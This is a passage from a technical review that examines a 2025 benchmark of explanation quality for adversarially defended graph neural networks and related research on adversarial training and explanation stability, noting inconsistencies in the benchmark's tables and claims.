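where $m_e$ is the mask entry for edge $e$. Suppose that no edge has a gradient larger than 0.01 and that the entries of the two masks differ by 2 in total. The predicted probability then changes by at most about 0.02. Where the model is this insensitive, the explainer can settle on quite different masks with almost the same loss. The inequality doesn't work in the other direction, so similar predictions are no evidence that the masks are similar.

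Redundant evidence in the data is another possible cause. Kosan and colleagues removed the explanations from the graphs, retrained the GNN on what was left, and often got similar accuracy, so the rest of the graph often also contained enough information to predict the label. The original model may not have used that information, though.

### When an explanation should change

An explanation describes the model's reasons, so it should change when they do. A smaller change is therefore not always better, though it has counted as better so far. In the fraud example, a good explanation of the "honest" prediction points to the three new friends. If random noise deletes one of those friendships, the average risk rises from 0.45 to 0.52 and the model predicts "fraud". The explanation should now point to the two risky old neighbours. An explainer that still highlighted the new friends would be more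 stable but wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues avoid this case by considering only noise that leaves the prediction the same, but the reasons for the prediction can still change. In a molecule with two NO₂ groups, deleting the one the explainer marked may leave the prediction unchanged, but the explanation then has to mark the other one. The benchmark's noise removes nodes, so it could cause changes like this.

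The theory behind STORE rules such cases out by assuming that an explanation stays the same when the graph grows. Chen and colleagues justify this by saying that irrelevant additions to a graph should not alter the explanation. But if one molecule's explanation is NO₂ group A and another's is group B, the assumption requires a molecule containing both groups to have both A and B as its explanation, which is impossible if each graph has only one. The assumption therefore holds only where the data have no such redundancy.

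Stability is also a poor indicator of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. In the tests by Agarwal and colleagues, GraphMASK was the most stable explainer on both the credit graph and Ogbn-arxiv. It was also the most faithful on the credit graph, but on Ogbn-arxiv it was the least faithful of the nine methods, which included two random baselines.

*GRAFT* includes an even simpler case, a baseline that ranks features by how often they occur in the data. Because it doesn't use the model, it selects the same features for every training seed and has a perfect stability of 1.00. It would also give a defended model and an undefended one the same explanation if both used the same data.

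## The 2025 benchmark: do defended models get better explanations?

Lukyanov and colleagues trained the same models with and without defences, ran the same explainers on them and compared the scores. The defended models scored better on nearly every measure, often by a wide margin, and Lukyanov and colleagues conclude that most popular defences make GNNs more interpretable. But some of their results don't fit this conclusion, and the scores alone can't show whether robustness caused the improvement.

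### How the experiments worked

The benchmark uses five datasets. Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed are citation networks. Photo and Computers are Amazon graphs whose edges join products that people buy together. The Amazon graphs are much denser. The average product has more than 30 neighbours, while the average paper has about 3 to 5, so a two-layer model draws on far more nodes when it classifies a product.

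The benchmark uses six models: two-layer versions of GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT and GIN, and three-layer versions of GCN and GraphSAGE. Lukyanov and colleagues trained each model for 200 passes over the data, using 80% of the nodes for training. They did this on every dataset under eight conditions, one for each defence and one with no defence, which makes 240 trained models per round.

Each round of the benchmark explained the predictions for 10 random nodes from each dataset, using the same nodes under every condition. This makes the comparison fairer, because some nodes are easier to explain than others. The paper doesn't report the number of rounds. The noise for the stability test affected at most 5% of the features and 5% of the nodes.

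Nearly all the results come from GNNExplainer. Lukyanov and colleagues used the slower SubgraphX only for the two GCNs on Cora, in five rounds of five nodes each. Even there, explaining one node sometimes took several hours.

The benchmark's pipeline allows an attack before the explainer runs, but Lukyanov and colleagues don't name one when describing these experiments, so the scores were presumably measured on clean graphs.

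### The results

The table compares the undefended models with the lowest and highest averages among the seven defences. Higher is better for fidelity, and lower is better for sparsity and stability. The last row is for SubgraphX and the others are for GNNExplainer.

| Graphs and layers | Fidelity, undefended | Fidelity, defended | Sparsity, undefended | Sparsity, defended | Stability, undefended | Stability, defended |
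|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation, 2 | 0.846 | 0.994–0.999 | 0.347 | 0.007–0.020 | 1.504 | 0.160–0.304 |
| Citation, 3 | 0.760 | 0.995 | 0.350 | 0.005–0.035 | 1.607 | 0.120–0.271 |
| Amazon, 2 | 0.796 | 0.883–0.908 | 0.798 | 0.306–0.361 | 2.227 | 0.458–1.014 |
| Amazon, 3 | 0.925 | 0.843–0.856 | 0.574 | 0.235–0.241 | 2.436 | 0.482–0.991 |
| Cora, SubgraphX | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.382–0.519 | 3.340 | 1.553–2.450 |

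The improvement was largest on the citation graphs. For two-layer models, about a third of the mask entries were non-zero without a defence and at most 2% with one. Noise changed the defended models' masks at most about a fifth as much as the undefended models' masks. Consistency also improved, but only from 0.990 to between 0.998 and 1.000. GNNExplainer's changes in the other settings were even smaller.

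The differences in sparsity and stability are much clearer than the gain in fidelity. On the citation graphs, the undefended models had a sparsity of 0.347 ± 0.062 and a stability of 1.504 ± 0.313, and the defended models differed from them by several times the spread. Fidelity rose from 0.846 ± 0.143 without a defence to nearly 1 with one, a gain about as large as the spread. Because every condition used the same nodes, Lukyanov and colleagues could have reported the change for each node, which would have shown more clearly whether fidelity had really improved.

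They suggest that the defences help by working like regularisation. Regularisation techniques stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, usually by keeping the learned function simple.

### Where the text and the tables disagree

For three-layer models on the Amazon graphs, fidelity fell from 0.925 without a defence to between 0.843 and 0.856 with one, although Lukyanov and colleagues write that all seven defences improved the interpretability metrics. The fall is smaller than the spread of about 0.1, so it might be chance. The rise for two-layer models on those graphs, which they count as an improvement, is also smaller than the spread and might be chance too.

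We can infer that the fall in fidelity happened on the Amazon Computers graph, not Amazon Photo, and was at least 0.13, nearly twice what the combined average suggests. Averaged over all eight conditions, the three-layer models' fidelity was 0.983 on Photo and 0.735 on Computers. The undefended models averaged 0.925 over the two graphs, so if no score can exceed 1, they must have scored at least 0.85 on Computers. The defended models must then have averaged about 0.72 or less there to bring the overall figure down to 0.735. By the same reasoning, they averaged at least 0.98 on Photo.

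In a later paper on the group's toolkit, *Framework GNN-AID Graph Neural Network Analysis, Interpretation and Defense* (2026), Lukianov (also spelled Lukyanov), Drobyshevskiy and colleagues also give "reduced fidelity under defense" as an example of a trade-off that researchers can study with the software. The remark appears in a list of uses for the toolkit, without any numbers. It might refer to the result on Computers or to newer experiments, since the toolkit had by then grown from seven defences to nine and from eight explanation methods to ten.

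The remark would also be consistent with the fidelity formula printed in the benchmark paper. Under that formula, lower scores are better, and the defended models do worse in three of the four GNNExplainer settings. But the benchmark's code probably didn't compute that formula.

In the benchmark paper, Lukyanov and colleagues recommend fidelity for comparing explainers because, they say, defences and architectures hardly affect it. But fidelity measured with GNNExplainer rose by about 0.15 for two-layer models on the citation graphs and by 0.235 for three-layer models. With SubgraphX, fidelity was 1.000, the highest possible score, under every condition, so those results neither confirm nor contradict the gains measured with GNNExplainer.

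The paper's text also conflicts with its tables on adversarial training. Lukyanov and colleagues single it out as bad for stability, and suggest it creates a very complicated boundary between the classes, so a little noise can change the explanation. The next table gives each defence's stability scores.

| Defence | Citation, 2 layers | Citation, 3 layers | Amazon, 2 layers | Amazon, 3 layers | Cora, SubgraphX |
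|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.167 | 0.120 | 0.458 | 0.482 | 1.553 |
| GNNGuard | 0.184 | 0.178 | 0.714 | 0.753 | 1.885 |
| Adversarial training | 0.257 | 0.229 | 0.622 | 0.713 | 2.068 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.160 | 0.150 | 0.791 | 0.781 | 1.660 |
| Distillation | 0.177 | 0.170 | 0.579 | 0.738 | 2.190 |
| Quantisation | 0.201 | 0.180 | 0.803 | 0.763 | 1.958 |
| Autoencoder | 0.304 | 0.271 | 1.014 | 0.991 | 2.450 |
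| None | 1.504 | 1.607 | 2.227 | 2.436 | 3.340 |

The autoencoder is the worst defence in every column. Adversarial training ranks second to last on the citation graphs but beats most of the other defences on the Amazon graphs. It scores much better than no defence in every setting, so there is no loss of stability to attribute to a complicated decision boundary.

Lukyanov and colleagues may have swapped the column headings for adversarial training and the autoencoder. If so, their remark refers to the right defence in all five settings, but it is still wrong to call the effect harmful, because every defence improved stability.

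### The Jaccard explanation relies on edges that the explainer did not score

Jaccard edge removal gave good stability, but its sparsity scores varied more than those of the other defences. Lukyanov and colleagues attribute this to how many edges the filter deletes. If it deletes most of a node's edges, the explainer may mark nearly all the remaining ones as important. If it deletes only a few, the explainer may concentrate on fewer edges and score them higher. These effects change sparsity in opposite directions, which would make it vary more.

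The explanation is plausible in general, but the benchmark's settings switch off GNNExplainer's edge mask. According to the library's user guide, Debian's *explain.rst*, users choose a type of edge mask if they want edge scores. Without an edge mask, GNNExplainer could not single out a few important links.

An older interface in PyTorch Geometric does return an edge mask in this case, with a 1 for every edge within reach of the model's layers and a 0 for every other edge. If the benchmark's program counted that mask, deleting edges would have changed the sparsity score. But the result would still not support a claim about which edges the explainer rated as important, because the mask marks only which ones the model could reach.

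On the citation graphs, Jaccard's feature masks had more non-zero entries than those of the other defences. Its sparsity was 0.020 for two-layer models and 0.035 for three-layer models, compared with 0.010 or less for the other defences in both cases. Deleting edges should have the opposite effect, because if the filter cuts a paper off from most of its neighbours, their words can no longer affect its prediction. The cause is unclear.

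### From better scores to an argument about robustness

One could use the benchmark to argue that robustness itself makes GNNs easier to explain:

1. Defended models are robust.
2. Defended models score better than undefended ones.
3. The scores measure the quality of explanations.
4. Therefore, robustness improves explanations.

Lukyanov and colleagues do not make the argument in this form. Their main claim is that adding a defence improves interpretability, which could be true even if the defence did not make the model robust. But they study the relationship between robustness and interpretability, so readers may well draw the stronger conclusion.

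### Are the defended models robust?

The benchmark reports no accuracies on clean or attacked graphs, so it provides no direct evidence that its defended models were robust. If the graphs were clean, they contained no fake edges, and Jaccard and GNNGuard could only delete or weaken real ones.

Studying explanations on clean graphs is still useful. *GNNGuard* (2020) points out that defenders do not usually know whether someone has attacked their graph, so a defence also has to work well when nobody has. But good explanations on clean graphs would not show whether the explanations remain good during an attack, when a user may need them most.

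Other experiments provide some evidence that defended models are robust. In *GNNGuard*, a GCN with the defence did 19.8% better than one without it on Cora after Metattack had changed 25% of the edges. Metattack was not designed to get past GNNGuard, but Mujkanovic and colleagues later built an attack for that purpose. Lukyanov and colleagues' accuracy tests on Cora also showed that adversarial training and gradient regularisation help against PGD, an evasion attack.

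The Jaccard results are a problem for the argument. In the same experiments, Jaccard on its own lowered accuracy under PGD from 57% to 46%, so it made the model easier to fool with that attack. Yet in the benchmark it had the best stability in four of the five settings and was a close second in the fifth. A defence can evidently improve the stability score without making the model robust to every kind of attack.

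If robustness were the cause, we might expect the more robust defences to have better explanations. Under PGD, adversarial training reached an accuracy of 78%, gradient regularisation 70% and Jaccard 46%. For three-layer models on the citation graphs, the stability ranking was the reverse, with scores of 0.229, 0.150 and 0.120. But the accuracies come only from Cora, perhaps with different settings, and three defences are too few to establish a trend. On the Amazon graphs, adversarial training had better stability than gradient regularisation. So these results don't clearly show that explanations get better or worse as robustness increases.

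### Did all seven defences really help?

GNNExplainer's results at first appear to strongly support the claim that defended models score better. The defended average was better than the undefended one in 105 of 112 comparisons, which cover four settings, four measures and seven defences. The exceptions are the seven fidelity scores for three-layer models on the Amazon graphs.

But these comparisons are not independent, because each undefended average appears in seven of them. If the undefended runs happened to produce unusually poor explanations, all seven defences would seem to help.

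For two-layer models on the citation graphs, five of the seven defences had the same sparsity score and spread, 0.010 ± 0.012. For three-layer models on those graphs, all seven had a fidelity of 0.995 ± 0.011. The defences work very differently, from deleting edges to rounding features, so we would expect their effects to differ more. The fidelity scores may be equal because nearly every explanation preserved the prediction, with the same few difficult nodes failing each time. The close match between the sparsity scores is harder to account for.

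Quantisation is a better test, because simple rounding leaves Cora's binary features unchanged. A model trained with this defence should therefore get about the same scores as an undefended one.

The benchmark doesn't report sparsity separately for each defence on Cora, but its averages limit the possible values. Over all eight conditions, the two-layer models averaged 0.074 on Cora, 0.033 on CiteSeer and 0.053 on PubMed. The undefended models averaged 0.347 over the three datasets, so their three scores add up to about 1.04. If every defended model scored zero, the undefended score would be 8 × 0.033, or about 0.26, on CiteSeer and about 0.42 on PubMed, and it can't be higher than that on either. Their score on Cora was therefore at least 0.34, allowing for rounding. With quantisation, the average over the three datasets was 0.010, so the score on Cora was at most about 0.03.

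A defence that should have changed nothing therefore seems to have made the masks on Cora more than ten times sparser. Rounding would have changed the features if the program had first divided each paper's features by their sum, but it would then have removed nearly all the words from the model's input. In either case, the result would not be good evidence that the defence had made a working model easier to explain.

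The undefended score on Cora is also too high for the type of mask in the listed settings. In PyTorch Geometric, this mask has a separate entry for every feature of every node. Entries for words that a paper doesn't contain end up as zero, so only about 1.3% of the entries on Cora can be non-zero. The limit is roughly the same for any group of typical papers within the graph, and the score of 0.34 is far above it.

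The program must have counted something else, at least for the undefended models. It might have combined the entries for each word and counted the word if it mattered in any paper. By that count, at least 490 words would have mattered to a typical undefended prediction on Cora, and at most about 45 to a typical prediction from a model with quantisation. Or the undefended runs may have used a different type of mask from the defended ones. That would explain why seven such different methods all seemed to help by about the same amount, but the published results are not enough to confirm it.

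The SubgraphX results provide some evidence that the difference is real. The defended models again did better, with consistency between 0.924 and 0.996, compared with 0.799 for the undefended models. Their masks were also sparser and more stable. SubgraphX does not use gradients, so GNNExplainer's rule of setting entries with zero gradients to zero cannot have caused these results.

However, the number of layers may have affected this comparison. Lukyanov and colleagues report an average SubgraphX stability of 2.047 for the two-layer GCN, 3.467 for the three-layer GCN and 2.205 overall. For the overall average to be 2.205, about eight ninths of the results must have come from the two-layer model. The averages for consistency and sparsity imply the same proportion. Running the two-layer model under all eight conditions and the three-layer model under only one would produce this proportion.

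If that one condition was the undefended one, some of the apparent benefit of a defence would come from having fewer layers. The undefended two-layer GCN would then have a stability of about 2.6, instead of the 3.34 in the table. The defended models average about 2.0, so the improvement would be much smaller but would not disappear. This reconstruction fits the reported consistency well but not the reported stability, so it is only a possibility.

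### Do the scores measure better explanations?

Sparsity and stability seem to provide two separate pieces of evidence for the defended models. But sparser masks also tend to be more stable, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of entries that move. When the number of non-zero entries falls from $k_0$ to $k_1$ and each still moves equally far, the distance shrinks by a factor of

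$$\sqrt{\frac{k_0}{k_1}}$$

For two-layer models on the citation graphs, the sparsity score fell from 0.347 without a defence to an average of 0.011 over the seven defences, a factor of about 31.5. If noise disturbed each non-zero entry as much as before, this change in sparsity alone would make the mask move 5.6 times less, the square root of 31.5. The distance actually fell by a factor of 7.3, from 1.504 to an average of 0.207. The table gives the same calculation for all five settings.

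| Graphs and layers | Reduction in non-zero entries | Expected reduction in distance | Observed reduction | Observed divided by expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation, 2 | 31.5 times | 5.6 times | 7.3 times | 1.3 |
| Citation, 3 | 32.7 times | 5.7 times | 8.7 times | 1.5 |
| Amazon, 2 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times | 3.1 times | 2.0 |
| Amazon, 3 | 2.4 times | 1.6 times | 3.3 times | 2.1 |
| Cora, SubgraphX | 1.9 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 1.2 |

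On the citation graphs, sparser masks could account for most of the improvement in stability. On the Amazon graphs, instability still falls by about half after allowing for sparsity. The defences may have made the individual mask entries steadier, or only smaller. This calculation is rough because it uses averages over different datasets and models. It also assumes that all entries move equally far, although noise can turn some of them on or off completely.

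Some of the remaining difference may also come from GNNExplainer's variation between runs. In a similar test in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021), this variation kept GNNExplainer's robustness score well below perfect even with no added noise. If defended models reduced this variation, the benchmark's stability score would improve even if they were as sensitive to changes in the graph as undefended models.

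Fidelity and sparsity together give better evidence that defended models get better explanations. A smaller explanation usually preserves the prediction less well, because it leaves out more of the input. In three of the four GNNExplainer settings, the defended models had both smaller masks and higher fidelity, so the smaller masks did not come at the expense of fidelity. For three-layer models on the Amazon graphs, the masks were less than half as large but fidelity was lower, which may be the usual trade-off.

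Smaller masks with higher fidelity could mean that a few features account for the model's predictions, but a model that gives every node the same answer would produce the same pattern. That is unlikely for adversarial training and gradient regularisation, since models with these defences were about as accurate as undefended models on clean Cora in the first GNN-AID paper. We don't know whether the benchmark's models were equally accurate. Even an accurate model's prediction can stay the same when most of the input is missing, for instance because the model is very confident.

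Reporting $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ as well would help here, since deleting the few marked features should lower the model's confidence only if they really mattered.

Lukyanov and colleagues caution that current interpretability metrics either hardly respond to changes in a model or respond to so many factors that it is hard to tell how a particular change affected interpretability. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that explainers give different results on defended and undefended models than that defended models have better explanations.

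### What could have caused the difference?

Even if the defended models did have better explanations, robustness might not be the reason. The regularisation that Lukyanov and colleagues propose could improve both robustness and explanations without either causing the other. It could also improve explanations in a model that remained easy to attack.

Such an effect could be large here, because their undefended models appear to have had little regularisation. The architectures they list have no dropout, a common form of regularisation that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They used the default settings of the Adam training algorithm, which in PyTorch include no penalty on large weights. Almost any form of regularisation might have improved these models, even one that isn't considered a defence. In the tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues, the undefended GCN beat almost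 half of the defences, which suggests that tuning alone can help a lot.

Regularisation describes some of the seven defences better than others. It describes gradient regularisation well, since that defence directly penalises steep changes in the output, and adversarial training reasonably well. It does not describe quantisation on Cora, where the features are already round numbers and should stay the same. Yet quantisation and gradient regularisation both had a sparsity of 0.010 for two-layer models on the citation graphs. If regularisation were the main cause, we would expect a strong penalty to have a larger effect than quantisation.

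A placebo defence, one that changes nothing, would help to separate these causes. Researchers could run a model with this placebo through the same code as the defended models, then apply the explainer with the same settings. If its scores matched those of the real defences, the gap between defended and undefended models would come from how the code handled the two groups. If its scores matched those of the undefended models, researchers could then add dropout or a penalty on large weights to the undefended models and see how much of the gap remained.

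To test whether robustness itself is linked to better explanations, researchers would also need to measure each model's accuracy under attacks designed for its defence and compare explanations of the same size. They could then see whether the models that resist attacks best also have the best explanations, and whether this still holds among models with similar accuracy on clean graphs.

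## Why adversarial training might improve explanations, and when it does not

The benchmark can't show whether robustness caused the better scores, because seven very different defences all seemed to help. But there is a specific argument that adversarial training should improve explanations. Training a model to resist small changes in its input should make its response smoother, and a smoother model should have steadier explanations that rely on fewer inputs. This argument comes mostly from research on images. It is strongest for gradient-based explanations, weaker for GNNExplainer's masks, and weaker still for edges.

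### The smoothness argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Adversarial training makes the output change less when the input moves a small distance from a training example.
2. If the output changes less, the model's response is less curved, so its slope is similar at nearby inputs.
3. A gradient explanation is that slope, so it also changes less.
4. The training discourages the model from relying on many weak features, so the explanation concentrates on fewer of them.

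Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, prove the link between curvature and gradient explanations for a one-layer model, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ holds the weights and $H$ is the activation function. The explanation is the gradient, $\phi(x) = H'(w \cdot x)\,w$. As in the bound by Agarwal and colleagues, noise can change the explanation only through the slope $H'$. The curvature $H''$ limits how fast the slope can change:

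$$\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert \leq \Big(\sup_z |H''(z)|\Big)\, \lVert w \rVert^2\, \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

If $H$ is a sigmoid, its curvature is never more than about 0.096. With weights of length 3 and noise of length 0.1, the explanation can move by at most 0.087. Halving the weights cuts this limit to a quarter, 0.022. Where the sigmoid is equally steep, the explanation only halves in size, so it also becomes steadier relative to its size. Dividing every entry of a mask by ten does not have this effect, because it shrinks the mask and its changes equally.

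A linear model illustrates why adversarial training might lead a model to use fewer features. If an attacker can move every feature by $\epsilon$, the score can change by up to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose a model has a weight of 1 on one feature and 0.01 on each of 500 others. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attacker can change the score by up to 0.1 through the strong feature and 0.5 through the weak ones together. Adversarial training therefore favours dropping the weak features unless they improve the predictions a lot.

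### A steady output can have an unsteady gradient

The weakest step is the inference that a steadier output is also less curved. The function $f(x) = 0.01\sin(100x)$ never changes by more than 0.02, so it is very robust. But its slope goes from 1 to −1 when $x$ increases by only 0.031, which would reverse the sign of a gradient explanation.

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to images that left a neural network's output almost constant but let them choose the explanation. In one example, the new explanation showed the words "this explanation was manipulated". They traced the problem to the geometry of the network's function and derived an upper limit on how much such changes can alter an explanation.

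A theorem in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that two models can agree on every possible data point and still have completely different slopes in the directions that lead away from the data. Adversarial training reduces this difference because it also trains the model a short distance away from the data, but it limits how much the output changes there, not how much the slope changes.

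*Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) gives an example of a one-layer GNN in which a node receives four messages, two of which cause the prediction. Rotating the other two message vectors changes a gradient-based explanation but not the predicted class.

Lukyanov and colleagues suggest that adversarial training creates a very complicated boundary between classes. This could still be consistent with the smoothness argument, because the model's output could be flat close to the training examples and change steeply between them.

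The formula also assumes that the activation function's slope changes gradually. The GNNs in the benchmark all use ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, so the formula gives no finite limit for them. The formula gives a reason to expect an effect in real networks but doesn't prove there is one.

### What carries over to masks and edges

GNNExplainer searches for its mask rather than computing a gradient at the original input. During the search, most of the mask entries that matter stay fairly close to 0.5, so on Cora a word with a value of 1 enters the model as roughly 0.5. The benchmark's adversarial training moved features by only 0.01, so the explainer runs the model on inputs about 50 times further from the real data than the training did. The model may also be smooth at that distance, but the training does nothing to ensure it.

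A smoother model could make masks less repeatable, because the explainer can produce quite different masks when the model is insensitive to changes in its input. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* attributes GNNExplainer's poor robustness to the way it optimises each graph separately, which retraining the GNN would not change.

The claim about fewer features carries over better. If a model stops using a feature, hiding it no longer affects the prediction, so GNNExplainer's size penalty will lower the feature's score.

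Edges are a harder case because they are either present or absent. The formula's limit grows in proportion to the size of the change. Deleting an edge changes an entry of the adjacency matrix by 1, so even if the formula applied to edges, the limit would be 100 times looser than for a feature change of 0.01. Training against feature changes also doesn't directly limit how the model responds to a new edge. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) and *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) both describe attacks that change a GNN's explanations but not its predictions.

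### An early test on molecules and Bitcoin accounts

Loveland, Hiszpanski and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on GNNs in a short, early study, *Reliable Graph Neural Network Explanations Through Adversarial Training*. They used two datasets and one architecture, a two-layer GCN, and trained each version of the model 10 times from different starting values.

They used two kinds of adversarial training, one that perturbed the input features and one that perturbed the hidden-layer vectors summarising each node's neighbourhood. The second kind was an indirect substitute for changing the edges.

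The first task was to distinguish 402 explosives from 2,524 pharmaceuticals by their molecular graphs. Loveland and colleagues explained the predictions with plain gradients and with GradCAM, which combines a hidden layer's vectors with their gradients to score each node. They had no correct explanations to compare the results with, so they ran each explainer on the trained GCN and on an untrained one with random weights. If the two explanations are similar, they reflect little of what the model learned, so a lower correlation is supposed to mean a more reliable explanation. The table gives the average correlations over 50 random comparisons for each trained model.

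| Training | Plain gradient | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Input features perturbed | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Hidden vectors perturbed | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Only the plain gradient explainer improved, and only when training perturbed the input features. Loveland and colleagues write that adversarial training helped both explainers, but any gain for GradCAM was too small to appear in the rounded averages. Even at the best correlation, 0.41, the explanations had a lot in common with those of an untrained network.

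The measure would also count an explainer that returned random scores as ideal, because its correlation would be about zero. A low correlation is therefore a useful check to pass, but it can't establish that an explanation is correct.

The improvement came with little loss of accuracy. The ordinary models correctly classified 99% of the molecules and 93% of the Bitcoin accounts, and adversarial training changed these figures by at most 2 points. However, Loveland and colleagues did not report accuracy under attack, so we don't know how robust the retrained models were.

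In a blind test, one domain expert saw the different methods' explanations for 50 molecules in random order and chose the one that best matched their chemical intuition. The expert chose the plain gradient with adversarial training 84.6% of the time. That percentage can't come from exactly 50 choices, since 42 would be 84% and 43 would be 86%, but the preference was clearly strong. The expert noted that this method's explanations marked whole nitro groups (NO₂), which are common in explosives, while the others were scattered and rarely concentrated on a known chemical group.

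This result doesn't fully agree with the claim that adversarial training produces shorter explanations. The expert preferred explanations that covered a complete group, and Loveland and colleagues describe the less useful ones as "relatively sparse".

The test also measured whether the explanations looked right to a chemist, not whether they matched the model. If the ordinary GCN relied on scattered atoms, a scattered explanation of it would be correct. Adversarial training may have made the GCN rely more on nitro groups, which would improve the basis for the model's predictions more than the explainer's ability to identify it.

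Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Graph Curvatures*, object that retraining produces a different model and misleading explanations. The objection matters most to someone who wants to explain a model already in use, and less if the adversarially trained model is the one people will use. Their own method leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the explainer, using geometric properties of the graph. In tests on nine datasets, they report explanations up to 10% more robust than those of the original explainers, with higher fidelity in 80% of cases.

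### Does the training have to target what the explainer scores?

The second task was to identify trustworthy accounts in a network of 3,783 Bitcoin users. Loveland and colleagues used GNNExplainer to find the important connections for 50 accounts, then compared its choices with known answers. Neither kind of adversarial training made GNNExplainer's explanations noticeably more precise.

They suggest that the perturbation has to act on the part of the graph that the explainer scores. On the molecules, they perturbed the node features and used explainers that focus on features. On the Bitcoin network, they explained edges but never perturbed them directly. Perturbing hidden vectors mixes the effects of features and edges, so it may not have made the model much less sensitive to either.

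The idea is plausible, but the experiments can't test it separately because the dataset, the explainer and the measure of quality all changed between the two tasks. Any of these changes could explain the different results. For example, GNNExplainer might have failed to improve because its search is unreliable.

The results on molecules support the idea only in part. As expected, perturbing the features improved the plain gradient's explanations and perturbing the hidden vectors did not. But GradCAM didn't improve with either kind of perturbation, so matching the perturbation to the explanation method isn't always enough to improve explanations, even if it is necessary.

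The benchmark by Lukyanov and colleagues appears to be the only later test of post-hoc explanations for adversarially trained GNNs, and it raises doubts about whether training must perturb the same kind of input that the explainer scores. Its adversarial training perturbed features, GNNExplainer scored features, and the stability of the feature masks improved. But Jaccard removal, which changes only edges, improved their stability even more. The benchmark's problems limit how much we can conclude from this comparison.

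A proper test would be to train one GNN against feature changes and another against edge changes on the same data, then generate both feature and edge explanations for each. If Loveland and colleagues are right, each kind of training should mainly improve the matching kind of explanation.

### Training against changes to edges

In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) trained GNNs against edge changes, and their models became much more robust than earlier ones. They first showed that experiments can be misleading when the test nodes are already in the training graph. A model could memorise the clean graph and use it in place of any graph the attacker supplies, which would make its predictions perfectly robust. To prevent this, they added the test nodes only after training.

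They obtained the best results with GPRGNN, a model that learns how much weight to give to nodes at different distances. It first computes class scores $H$ from each node's own features, then combines them across the graph. Before the final conversion to probabilities, the score of node $v$ for class $c$ is

$$s_{vc} = \sum_u T_{vu} H_{uc}$$

where $T_{vu}$ is the weight that node $v$ gives to node $u$. Gosch and colleagues call this model interpretable because these weights are visible, so they didn't need a post-hoc explainer. Each term in the sum is also the exact contribution of one node to the score. The weights don't show which features of that node mattered, or which edges its influence passed through.

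What the model learned depended on the attacks used in training. Earlier work limited only the total number of changed edges, which let an attacker replace the whole neighbourhood of many nodes. When Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN this way on a small social network, it learned to ignore the graph almost completely. When they also limited the changes around each node, the model became robust and still used the graph. In most of their experiments, this limit was half the node's edges.

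The table shows accuracy on Citeseer, in percent. The attack used full knowledge of each model and changed up to 25% of the edges, within the limit for each node.

| Model and training | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary | 72.0 | 45.3 |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 74.2 | 50.8 |
| GPRGNN, adversarial with only a total limit | 72.6 | 68.5 |
| GPRGNN, adversarial with a limit for each node | 73.7 | 70.1 |

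The two adversarially trained models have similar accuracies but learned to use the graph very differently. On Citeseer, the model trained with only a total limit learned coefficients similar to those earlier researchers had found when a graph contained no useful information. An edge explainer might produce short, stable explanations for that model simply because the edges had little effect on its predictions. Accuracy under attack would not reveal this, so a study of edge explanations should also check how much each model relies on its edges.

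Gosch and colleagues also found evidence against a simple link between robustness and smoothness. A GPRGNN trained normally on Citeseer mostly made linked nodes more alike. Adversarial training with only a total limit on the attack made the model emphasise differences between linked nodes instead. Training with a limit for each node kept the original pattern, but the model also used more of the rapidly varying signals in the graph. They note that this conflicts with an earlier theoretical result about which GNNs should be stable.

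### What the image study found

Bhusal and colleagues tested the smoothness argument directly on pictures of clothing (FMNIST) and on photographs (CIFAR-10 and ImageNette). They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added smoothing step. For each dataset, they explained the models' predictions on 1,000 test images that all three models had classified correctly.

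They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when every pixel has the same importance and close to 1 when a single pixel has nearly all of it. Higher therefore means sparser. For one kind of stability, they added random noise that did not change the predicted class and measured how similar the two explanations looked. For the other, they used relative output stability (ROS), which compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's raw class scores $z$:

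$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert (\phi(x) - \phi(x'))/\phi(x) \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

The maximum covers nearby images with the same predicted class, and lower is better. The table gives the results for plain gradients.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini index | ROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
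| FMNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| FMNIST, with smoothing | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10, with smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette, with smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

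Adversarial training made the explanations sparser on every dataset, though only slightly on ImageNette. It also made them look more alike before and after adding random noise. But it worsened ROS by 5% to 19%. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that it can make explanations fluctuate even when the model's output hardly changes.

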